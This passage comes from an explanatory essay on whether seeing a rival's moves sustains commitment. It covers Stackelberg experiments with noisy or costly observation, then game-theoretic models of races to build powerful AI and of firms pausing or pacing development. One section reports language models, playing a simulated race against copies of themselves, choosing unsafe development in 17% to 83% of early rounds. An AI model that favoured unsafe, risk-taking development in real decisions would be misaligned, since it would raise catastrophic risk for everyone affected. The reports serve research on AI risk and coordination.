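For any r, this has a single peak, so the leader has one best output and no reason to randomise. The follower can work out that output in advance, so it never pays to look, and r must be zero. *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) likewise finds that in many standard games, when looking has a small cost, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if nobody could see the leader's move. The result covers quantity competition, price competition between firms with different products, and indirect commitments of the kind that Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer analysed.

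In price competition, the follower also loses when it must pay to see the leader's choice. In the earlier example with two similar products, the follower earned about 2.3 more behind a visible price leader than under simultaneous choice, so a fee of 1 to see the leader's price would be worth paying. But once the leader has set its price, the follower is better off saving the fee and relying on its expectations. The leader knows this and doesn't raise its price, so both earn 64. A competitor has the same problem if it slows down hoping that its rival will notice and do the same. The rival could solve it by paying for observation in advance and in public, for example by signing and announcing a long contract for satellite images.

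### When looking is worth the fee

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's objection to Bagwell, that real followers always have some doubt about the leader's move, applies to paid observation too. But a slight doubt justifies only a tiny fee, because the follower's loss grows with the square of its error. In the chip market, a follower that misjudges the leader's output by 1 million chips loses 0.25, while an error of 0.2 million loses it only 0.01.

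The value of commitment also depends on what the follower can pay to see. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, distinguish what they call contests, where the follower can pay to see the leader's effort but not how effective it was, from tournaments, where the follower can pay to see the effectiveness. They find that commitment loses all its value in a contest, however low the cost of looking, but keeps it in a tournament if the cost is low enough.

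Suppose luck makes a chip factory's actual output differ from the plan, with a standard deviation of 1 million chips. Even a follower that knows the plan can't predict the actual output, so a report of that output is worth 0.25 to it on average. If the report costs 0.1, the follower always buys it, and the leader plans to make 6 million chips because it can count on a response. If the follower could instead pay 0.1 to see the plan, it would learn nothing new, so it wouldn't pay, and the leader would plan to make 4 million.

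In a technology race, rivals can usually guess a laboratory's budget more easily than what its research will produce. They therefore have more reason to pay to learn its results than its spending, and a laboratory that hopes to influence them can rely more on their checking its results than on their checking its spending.

### Choosing how good a report to buy

Pelosse, in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, points out that followers can often buy partial knowledge of the leader's choice. In Pelosse's model, two sides compete for a prize by spending effort, as in a lawsuit or a vote in parliament, and the follower chooses how precise a report it wants. If it chooses a precision of 0.7, the report gives the leader's true effort 70% of the time. Otherwise, the report gives an effort drawn at random from those the leader might have chosen, and the follower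 can't tell which kind of report it has received. Greater precision costs more, and perfect precision costs more than anyone can pay.

If the leader always makes the same effort, the follower buys no precision, and the outcome is the same as in a simultaneous contest. Pelosse argues that the leader can avoid this by choosing at random between the effort it would make under perfect observation and a slightly higher one. This gives the follower a reason to buy some precision if it is cheap enough. Pelosse assumes that the leader is the favourite to win, so the follower tries less hard when it expects more effort from the leader. According to Pelosse, the leader then does even better than it would if observation were free and perfect.

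Pelosse shows that the leader can do equally well with either of the two efforts, but doesn't prove that any other effort would be worse. This gap matters because the follower can't see the leader's plan, so a leader that is supposed to randomise between the two could secretly choose a third. Pelosse also attributes the different results to the kind of report on offer, with commitment losing its value when the follower can buy only a perfect one. That can't be the whole explanation, because the leader in Bagwell's example can keep its advantage even though the follower's only choice is a perfect report or none. Pelosse leaves markets like the chip market to future research.

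### Did people ignore noisy reports?

Theory allows a leader facing noisy reports or observation costs to keep all of its advantage or none of it, depending on the game and the equilibrium. Huck and Müller tested what people do in January and February 1998 at Humboldt University in Berlin. They used a game much like Bagwell's, with these payoffs in German marks (the leader's first):

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
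|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader plays C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The payoff differences are 1.60 times those in Bagwell's example, so the equilibria are the same. When the report can be wrong, the only pure-strategy equilibrium has both players always choosing C. When the report is always right, there is also a second, in which the leader plays S and the follower matches whatever it sees.

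In the main experiment, 120 economics students played five rounds each. They were divided equally among three versions of the game, in which the follower's report of the leader's choice was right 100%, 99% or 90% of the time. Another 22 students played ten rounds of the 90% version. Students kept the same role throughout and never met the same opponent twice.

In the noisy versions, the leader wrote a choice on a sticker and put it in an envelope. A draw from 100 numbered chips determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower read what was written there, made a choice, and then opened the envelope to see the leader's actual choice.

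| Accuracy of the report | Leaders | Chose S in the first round | Chose S in the last round | Chose S over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, five rounds | 20 | 75% | 70% | 77% |
| 99%, five rounds | 20 | 65% | 95% | 83% |
| 90%, five rounds | 20 | 35% | 70% | 51% |
| 90%, ten rounds | 11 | 27% | 82% | 71% |

Inexperienced leaders were less willing to commit when the report was noisier, but most learned to commit. Leaders ended up committing more often when the report was 99% accurate than when it was always right. Huck and Müller suspect that students in the version without noise understood the game after two rounds and got bored. Only three of the leaders' 23 choices of C in that version followed a bad experience with S. Huck and Müller published the study in 2000 with four versions of the game, and again found no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

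Followers mostly believed the reports. In the noisy versions, they answered a report of S with C in only 16 of 212 cases (7.5%). When the report was always right, they did so in 10.4% of cases, apparently to punish the leader. If followers always trust a report that is right 90% of the time, a leader earns an average of 4.48 marks from S and 3.52 from C. Leaders who tried S could therefore soon learn that it earned more.

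Huck and Müller tentatively suggest that experienced players reached the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader plays S as often as the report is right. The shares of leaders who chose S in the last rounds are compatible with this. But the ten-round session had only 11 leaders, nine of whom chose S, and that result is also compatible with a true rate of 60%. The followers' choices fit the equilibrium less well. In equilibrium, they would answer a report of C with S 49% of the time when the report is 99% accurate and 38% of the time when it is 90% accurate. Over all the noisy rounds, they did so only about 14% of the time.

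A simpler explanation is that some leaders kept playing C, which gave followers good reason to believe reports of C. In each of the last three rounds of the ten-round session, the same two of the 11 leaders played C, and they told the experimenters they found it less risky. With 18% of leaders playing C and a 10% error rate, a report of C was true about two times in three, so followers were right to act on it. These two students preserved the other leaders' advantage, because without them a report of C would always have been false.

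### Followers who punish the leader

Huck and Müller chose their payoffs so that concerns about fairness would have little effect on play. No combination of choices gave both players the same amount, and the two main outcomes were about equally unequal. In an ordinary duopoly, by contrast, the Cournot outcome gives both firms the same profit, so a follower may regard it as fair and resent a leader that makes more.

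This seems to have happened in the experiments on occasional observation by Müller and colleagues. Each firm could choose among 20 outputs, and the experimenters varied the chance that the follower saw the leader's output. The leader's advantage grew only weakly with this chance and was smaller than the theory predicts. Followers who did not see the leader's output tried to predict it and made the best reply to their prediction. Followers who did see it tended to produce slightly more than their best reply, and almost never less. Leaders then produced less than the theory predicts.

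Even a slight overreaction could have this effect in the chip market. If the leader makes 6 and the follower makes 3.5 instead of 3, the follower's profit falls by only 0.25, from 9 to 8.75. The leader's profit falls by 3, from 18 to 15, which is less than the 16 it would earn by giving up the attempt to lead.

Followers behave similarly when they always see the leader's output. Hildenbrand (2010), in *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition?*, reviews a 2001 experiment by Huck and others with 134 students. In theory, the leader should have made 12 units and earned 72, while the follower made 6 and earned 36. If both had chosen at the same time, each should have made 8 units and earned 64. When students met a new opponent each round, leaders mostly made fewer than 12 units and followers more than 6.

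Students came much closer to the theory when they competed on price. Hildenbrand describes an experiment by Kübler and Müller with 120 students. In theory, the leader should earn 58 and the follower 68, compared with 53 each if they choose simultaneously. The median prices in the last five rounds matched the theory. This is some evidence for the fairness explanation, because a price leader makes the follower better off, so the follower has nothing to punish. But the two experiments also used different numbers of rounds and different payoffs, so comparing them isn't a clean test.

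### Mistakes that make looking worthwhile

Morgan and Várdy (2004), in *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, let followers pay to see the leader's move. Leaders kept most of their advantage when the fee was low but lost it when the fee was high. Followers looked less often as the fee rose, which fits neither kind of equilibrium. In a pure equilibrium followers never pay, and in the mixed equilibrium that favours the leader, how often they look depends on the leader's payoffs, not on the fee.

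Mistakes can explain why followers pay to look at all. In a quantal-response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best, and everyone takes this into account. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that commitment regains its value under this assumption. Suppose a leader in Bagwell's example who intends S plays C by mistake 10% of the time. Looking is then worth 0.1 to a follower that expects S, so the follower would pay a fee of 0.05 every time but wouldn't pay 0.2.

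Leaders' mistakes give followers a reason to watch, which makes commitment worthwhile. But once followers have seen the move, resentment at its unfairness makes commitment less profitable. This may be why Huck and Müller's leaders kept nearly all of their advantage and Müller and colleagues' leaders did not.

### From students to companies and states

The experiments are good evidence against the claim that a little noise will make people disregard what they see. That didn't happen even among beginners. In the first round with 90% accuracy, followers answered 11 of the 13 reports of S by playing S. Only 10 of 31 leaders chose S, even though most followers would have believed the report.

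A race between companies or states may resemble that first round more than the last. The leaders in Huck and Müller's experiment learned to commit over several rounds, and after each one both players found out what the other had really done. A government that misreads a rival's weapons programme may not find out for years, and it can't replay the race against nine new opponents, as those leaders could. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether a laboratory or a government would commit in a race that happens once.

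The students also knew exactly how often the report was wrong, and the errors were random. Real leaders can plant false reports, as Khrushchev did by boasting about missiles, so a follower may not know how far to trust what it hears. And the students had no settled opinion of their opponents, like the US Air Force's opinion of the Soviet Union, that could lead them to dismiss a report.

Experimenters also assigned the roles of leader and follower, whereas real competitors must decide when to move. Hildenbrand describes a 2006 experiment by Müller in which both firms could produce early and then add to their output after seeing what the other had made. Only 8 of the 250 outcomes were close to the Stackelberg prediction, so even with perfect observation, one firm rarely took the lead while the other gave way.

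The amount of money at stake may also matter. The students in Huck and Müller's main experiment earned only about 25 marks on average, so a follower could punish a greedy leader at little cost. A company's directors might be less willing to give up profits out of resentment, while a government that thinks a rival is trying to dominate it might be more willing to accept losses. It is hard to tell from the laboratory markets how much more.

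## Early models of an AI race: whether knowing a rival's capability reduces risk

A race to build a dangerous technology differs from a patent race because a winner that skipped safety work can harm everyone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked in *Racing to the Precipice* whether competitors in such a race take more care when they know how capable their rivals are. They were surprised to conclude that more information increases the danger. Several later models of AI races build on the paper, but its formulas support a narrower conclusion than theirs.

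### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between zero and a fixed maximum, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster that affects every team.

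A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability determines how much a team can improve its chance of winning by skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, which often decides the race if capabilities range from 0 to 1, but rarely if they range from 0 to 10.

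Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; they know only their own; or they know everyone's. In all three, teams choose their safety levels at the same time, so no team can influence a rival by visibly taking more care.

### Two teams with numbers

Suppose there are two teams, A and B, with a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1. If neither knows any capabilities, they choose the same safety level and each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005, and winning is worth its safety level times its enmity. But it also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which costs it 0.005. The gain and the cost balance when

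safety = maximum capability / (2 × enmity)

Here that is 1, so both teams are completely safe.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses

safety = own capability / (1 + enmity)

up to a maximum of 1. A weak team takes fewer precautions because it seldom wins, so extra risk costs it little.

If both capabilities are public, the team ahead looks at the gap. With an enmity of 1, the team behind would accept any risk to avoid losing, so the team ahead must be fast enough to beat a rival that takes no precautions at all. In general it chooses

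safety = gap in capability / enmity

again up to a maximum of 1. The next table applies these rules to three pairs of teams.

| A's capability | B's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.4 | 20% | 80% |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 70% | 50% |

When teams know each other's capabilities, the risk is high if they are close in capability and low if they are far apart. When each team knows only its own capability, the risk comes from a weak winner, which requires both teams to be weak. If the maximum capability doubles, the chance that two strong teams are close falls by about half, but the chance that both teams are weak falls by three quarters. Knowing a rival's capability is therefore more dangerous than not knowing it when capabilities vary widely.

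The averages over all possible pairs of teams follow from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas:

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

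Risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A rival's secrecy can't create that condition, so the effect of observing a rival is the difference between the last two columns, which is mixed. With an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, learning the rival's capability makes no difference on average. With an enmity of 0.5, it reduces the risk when the maximum capability is below about 1.7 and increases it above that. Armstrong and colleagues note this exception, although their abstract says that more knowledge increases the danger.

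### When the team with the higher score can lose

In this model a tiny advantage in score guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model but add luck. Two states compete, and

chance that state 1 wins = exp(m × score 1) / (exp(m × score 1) + exp(m × score 2))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the state with the higher score becomes certain to win, and the results under public information become those of Armstrong and colleagues. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear.

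Two close rivals are much safer when luck makes the race less decisive, because a state that cuts corners then gains little for the risk it takes. If the rivals are equally capable and know it, each chooses a safety level of 2 / (m × enmity), up to 1. With an enmity of 1, they take full precautions when m is 2 but only a fifth of them when m is 10. The next table gives the risk for two of the earlier pairs, with public capabilities and an enmity of 1.

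| How decisive the race is (m) | Risk when A has 1.6 and B has 1.4 | Risk when A has 1.6 and B has 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 7% |
| 6 | 64% | 7% |
| 10 | 76% | 4% |
| No limit | 80% | 0% |

Luck slightly raises risk when the gap is wide, because the state far behind takes fewer precautions and sometimes wins. It lowers risk by much more when the rivals are close.

If states know only their own capability, the danger falls more slowly as luck plays a larger role. The winner then usually wins by a clear margin, so making the race slightly less decisive hardly changes what either state gains by cutting corners. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, which has a maximum capability of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. The difference can't be large in the most decisive races, because Armstrong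 and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% in both conditions for the same maximum capability and enmity.

### Which assumptions decide the answer

The two models mostly agree. In both, rivals who learn each other's capabilities take fewer risks if they are far apart and more if they are close. The overall effect depends on how often rivals are close and how strongly they then react. Widely varying capabilities make close races rarer, but they make weak winners rarer still. Enmity makes a state that is just behind more willing to gamble, and decisiveness determines whether the gamble can work. Armstrong and colleagues assumed the most decisive race possible, in which close rivals react most strongly, and emphasised results for high enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that public information can be safer even between bitter rivals if luck matters enough.

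Both models also assume at first that only the winner's precautions count. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption because the losing state may also run dangerous tests during the race. With an enmity of 1 and both states contributing equally to the risk, states that know neither their own capability nor their rival's may take only half the precautions they would take if only the winner's counted. Each state still bears the full burden of its own precautions, but they do only half as much to make its victory safe.

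In both models, a team may see its rivals' capabilities, which teams cannot choose, but never their decisions. There is therefore no first mover, and a team can't gain by committing publicly to safety. Teams also can't respond to each other over time. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain in a model by Fudenberg and Koh, where competitors can respond in this way.

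The models also fix the amount of information in advance, although real competitors choose what to reveal and whom to spy on. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about AI competition in which participants act as governments and companies. It reports that the theft of AI models or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. This is based on the impressions of the people who ran the game, not on a controlled experiment, but it suggests that secrecy in such a race would be incomplete.

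### Do past races fit?

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical examples. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, it publicly showed the United States that the two were close in the space race, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without provoking its rivals into a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues also think reliable information about Soviet missiles might have prevented the American build-up during the missile gap.

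The missile gap supports the model only in part. In the model, a state that knows it is far ahead should feel less pressure to race, but the United States kept building missiles after satellites revealed its lead. The model also describes how carefully states develop a technology rather than how many weapons they build. South Africa is a doubtful example too, because it may have had no rival close enough to race against.

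The atomic bomb is a better illustration of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast accurately when it would have a bomb, and the government then spent far more. It later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Greater certainty about the bomb was not the only reason for haste, since the United States had also entered the war by then. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one, so better information about a rival might have led at least one supporter of the race to hold back.

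### A chance of being found out

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds the possibility that outsiders discover unsafe work. In each round of the race, a developer chooses Safe, which costs 1, or Unsafe, which costs nothing and is 1.5 times as fast. The two competitors divide an income of 4 in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, but an unsafe developer may suffer a setback and lose everything.

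Unsafe work comes to light with a fixed probability each round. The offender then earns nothing in that round, because nobody adopts its product. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, write out the payoffs, which give these average earnings per round before any prize or setback:

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Unsafe work never discovered | Unsafe work discovered half the time |
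|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 1.5 |

Whether the discovery of unsafe work matters depends on the length of the race. In a race of a million steps, the final prize adds only about 0.01 per step, so developers care mainly about the earnings in the table. Suppose half the developers always choose Safe and half always choose Unsafe. If no one ever discovers unsafe work, the safe developers do better only when the chance of a setback exceeds 64%. If outsiders discover it half the time, the safe developers do better even when the chance of a setback is zero.

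In a race of 100 steps, the prize is worth at least 100 per step, so losing an occasional round's income hardly matters. Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy the strategies that earn most. They find that when the chance of a setback exceeds 33%, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but that developers mostly become safe only when it exceeds 78%. Neither figure depends on the chance of discovery. Discovery would presumably matter more if an unsafe developer lost the prize as well as one round's income.

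This chance of discovery determines whether customers punish unsafe work, unlike the observation probability in earlier sections, which determines whether the rival sees it. Some developers in the model start with Safe and then copy their rival's previous choice, which they always see correctly. Against unsafe rivals, this strategy does better than always choosing Safe when discovery is unlikely, but worse when it is likely.

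Cimpeanu and colleagues also let some developers compete with many more rivals than others do. Unsafe work then becomes less common in both short and long races.

### What a public commitment to caution could do

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. If the market is large enough, firms race even though the expected value of success is negative. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win.

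According to UChicago Harris, when a firm convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down too, and all of them may benefit. This is a first-mover advantage from restraint, like that of a price leader, so it depends on whether rivals can see that the firm really has slowed down.

### How people play a race in which they see everything

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a version of this race on people. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions. Participants played in pairs, each as a company. In every round they chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. Each round also paid the amounts in the "never discovered" column above.

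The race lasted at least five rounds, and after each round from then on it had a 20% chance of ending. The player who had gone further won 100, and players who tied split it. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Before each decision, players could see their rival's previous choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

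The researchers' two preregistered predictions failed. People chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. But people chose Unsafe more often in the 10% group, which the researchers added later.

When the researchers looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players followed their rivals. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had just chosen it.

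The evidence that falling behind leads players to take more risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step a player was behind raised that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in an analysis that excluded first-round choices. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the effect disappeared or reversed. A simpler analysis that did not separate these situations found no sign that players who were behind took more risks. Players who often choose Unsafe also tend to get ahead, which makes the effect of position hard to isolate.

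### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. They compared 60 records of play from each of seven models with records from 340 people. The table shows the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds for people and for six of the models.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
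|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

Models with similar totals could play differently. Pham and colleagues built a statistical model for each kind of player to see which facts best predicted its next choice. The rival's previous choice accounted for about half of the predictive weight for people and for Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-5-nano it accounted for only 4%, while the gap in progress accounted for 44%. People also differed more from one another than most models did from game to game.

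These results are weak evidence of how an AI system would act if it helped to run a real race. Changing the instructions to describe a more risk-loving executive raised a model's share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. It is also uncertain how well the models followed the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the comparison.

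Players in both experiments always saw their rival's progress and previous choices, and Fernández Domingos and Han leave varying this transparency to future work. Hiding a rival's choices might keep one player's Unsafe move from prompting the other to play Unsafe too. But it would also hide Safe moves, and a player who couldn't see them might assume the rival was playing Unsafe. The results of these experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

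## Hidden work inside AI companies: how delay in seeing a rival affects racing

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement to slow down together was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and studies two firms that can each stop for good but learn of the other's stop only after a delay. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms speed up and slow down as they like, while their newest models stay hidden until release. Firms in this second model wait for news that a rival has cheated, rather than news that it has stopped.

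### Why perfect sight caps the race

In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms develop at the same fixed speed until they stop, and neither can restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Development also risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate of this disaster depends only on the more advanced technology and drops to zero once both firms have stopped. A firm that stops alone keeps its technology, but its profit falls as its rival advances, and the rival may still cause the disaster.

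Suppose each firm sees at once when the other stops. If one has stopped, the other gains from continuing as long as its profits grow at a higher percentage rate than the hazard. The ceiling is the point where this ceases to be true for two firms that are level. Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms never go past it in equilibrium. A firm that stops at the ceiling knows that its rival will see this and stop too, because going on alone is no longer worth the risk. Continuing can't be better, since the firm wouldn't gain from it even if the rival's technology stayed where it was. The argument also works with more than two firms, because each firm that stops can count on the remaining ones to see it and follow.

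Competition still takes the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, and often further. In one example, each firm earns a share of a prize, and both the prize and the share grow as it advances. With one set of parameters, a monopolist would stop after about 1.9 units of time, but in one equilibrium both competing firms continue to the ceiling, at about 3.5. The formulas imply a 44% chance of disaster by the monopolist's stopping point and 78% by the ceiling. The firms accept such risks because they count only their own profits.

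### When news of a stop travels slowly

Suppose a firm learns only after a random lag that its rival has stopped. News arrives at a rate ω, so the average lag is 1/ω. The news is never wrong, but a firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still working or has stopped but the news hasn't arrived yet.

In Fudenberg and Koh's main numerical example, a firm's own development raises its profit at a rate α of 0.5, and its rival's development lowers it at a rate β of 0.25. The hazard λ is 1, so disaster strikes after one unit of time on average, and the discount rate r is 0.1. Because the hazard exceeds α, the ceiling is zero, and each firm would stop immediately if it knew the other had. Per unit of current profit, the possible outcomes are worth:

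both stop now = 1/r = 10

both race forever = 1/(r + λ − α + β) = 1/0.85 = 1.18

one stops and its rival never finds out = 1/(r + λ + β) = 1/1.35 = 0.74

If the rival does find out, at rate ω, and then stops too, the firm that stopped first gets part of the difference between 10 and 0.74:

value of stopping first = 0.74 + 9.26 × ω/(ω + 1.35)

This equals the 1.18 from racing when

ω = rα/(λ − α + β) = 0.05/0.75 = 1/15

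If the average lag is longer than 15 units of time, a firm that expects its rival to race until it hears of a stop does better by racing too. Both then race forever, and disaster is certain. They could still stop together if each expected the other to, but slow news makes endless racing an equilibrium as well, which perfect sight rules out. If the average lag is shorter than 15, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium unless disaster strikes first. (The numbers break a condition that Fudenberg and Koh state for this example, that r be greater than α − β, but all the payoffs above are finite without it.)

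The race lasts one unit of time on average, so news with an average lag of 15 has only a 6% chance of arriving before the disaster. The firms would take that chance because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. With a hazard of 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.5, the same formula gives a critical average lag of 1.4, so we can infer little from the example about how fast news would have to be in a real race.

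### Waiting for the other firm to stop first

Even when firms learn of each other's decisions quickly enough to make stopping first worthwhile, each would still rather stop second, because it could gain some ground before learning that its rival had stopped and then stop safely. Economists call this a war of attrition, and the technology can pass the ceiling while each firm waits for the other to stop.

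Fast news keeps the contest short. In the example, outlasting the rival is worth about 7.5 times the average lag, while each unit of time in which both firms keep racing costs each of them about 7.5. Holding out for much longer than one average lag therefore costs more than it could gain. Fudenberg and Koh turn this reasoning into a general limit on how far the race can overshoot the ceiling on average:

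average overshoot ≤ 1/ω + eΛ/(κ(ω − c)), where c = eΛ(r + Λ)/κ

Here e is about 2.718, κ is the lowest rate at which an equally advanced rival's progress erodes a firm's profit, and Λ is the highest combined rate of hazard and erosion. The first term covers the time the second firm takes to learn that the first has stopped, and the second term covers the wait until the first firm stops.

In the example, κ is 0.25 and Λ is 1.25, which makes c about 18.3. The limit therefore applies only when the average lag is below about 0.055. With an average lag of 0.01, the average overshoot is at most 0.18, and because the hazard is 1, the chance of disaster is also at most 18%. Halving the lag to 0.005 cuts the limit to 0.08. These are worst cases over all equilibria, and the firms may well stop much sooner.

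### Doubt about whether the rival would ever stop

So far, each firm has known that its rival would stop if it heard the right news. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the rival may be a type that never stops. They measure trust by the odds that the rival isn't this type. At odds of 0.09, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop.

Two firms that are willing to stop racing can stop at the same moment, each trusting the other to do its part, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it finds out. Faster news of a rival's decision makes stopping first more attractive but undermines stopping together, because a firm that is supposed to stop now can keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped.

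The table shows this calculation for odds of 0.09, which is a probability of 0.083. The columns for stopping together and waiting for proof assume that a willing rival stops now, while the other two assume that it races until it hears of a stop. For example, stopping together is worth 0.083 × 10 + 0.917 × 0.74 = 1.51.

| Average lag | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
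| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When the average lag is 3.3, waiting for proof that the rival has stopped takes too long, so willing firms can stop together. Endless racing is also an equilibrium, because neither firm would stop first. When the lag is 1, a firm does better to wait for proof than to stop on trust, but still doesn't gain by stopping first, so both firms race forever in every equilibrium. When the lag is 0.5, a firm gains by stopping first. The thresholds are average lags of 2.3 (ω ≈ 0.43) and 0.56 (ω ≈ 1.79). Between them, firms see each other's decisions too quickly to stop together on trust, but too slowly for either to gain by stopping first.

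Fudenberg and Koh correctly conclude that faster detection alone need not solve the coordination problem, but in this example it does harm only within a narrow range of beliefs. By their formulas, faster news can make racing the only outcome, where stopping was possible before, only if each firm puts the chance that its rival would stop between about 7% and 12%. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, the range is 34% to 42%, where firms have considerable doubt but are far from certain that their rival is reckless. In the original example, if firms put the chance below about 5%, even instant news can't end the race.

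The improvement is also modest when stopping first is only just worthwhile. In that case, there is an equilibrium in which one firm, if willing, stops at once and the other follows when it hears. But with an average lag of 0.5, Fudenberg and Koh's upper bound on the chance that two willing firms both plan to race forever is still 90%, and it falls only to 30% as the lag approaches zero. More trust lowers the bound much faster, since doubling the odds that a rival is willing cuts it to a quarter.

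### Three levels of risk when firms can change speed

In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the heads of several other American AI companies soon voiced their support. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* examines when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

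Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment and can pause and resume freely. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. A hazard exists only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it may grow with the firm's distance from it. A firm races by developing at speed 1 and paces by advancing along the threshold at speed g. As before, a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

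The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual risk. The table uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. In the equilibria considered, a firm's behaviour depends only on current capabilities and the threshold, which both firms can see.

| Effective hazard | With these numbers | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, and firms can't sustain pacing |
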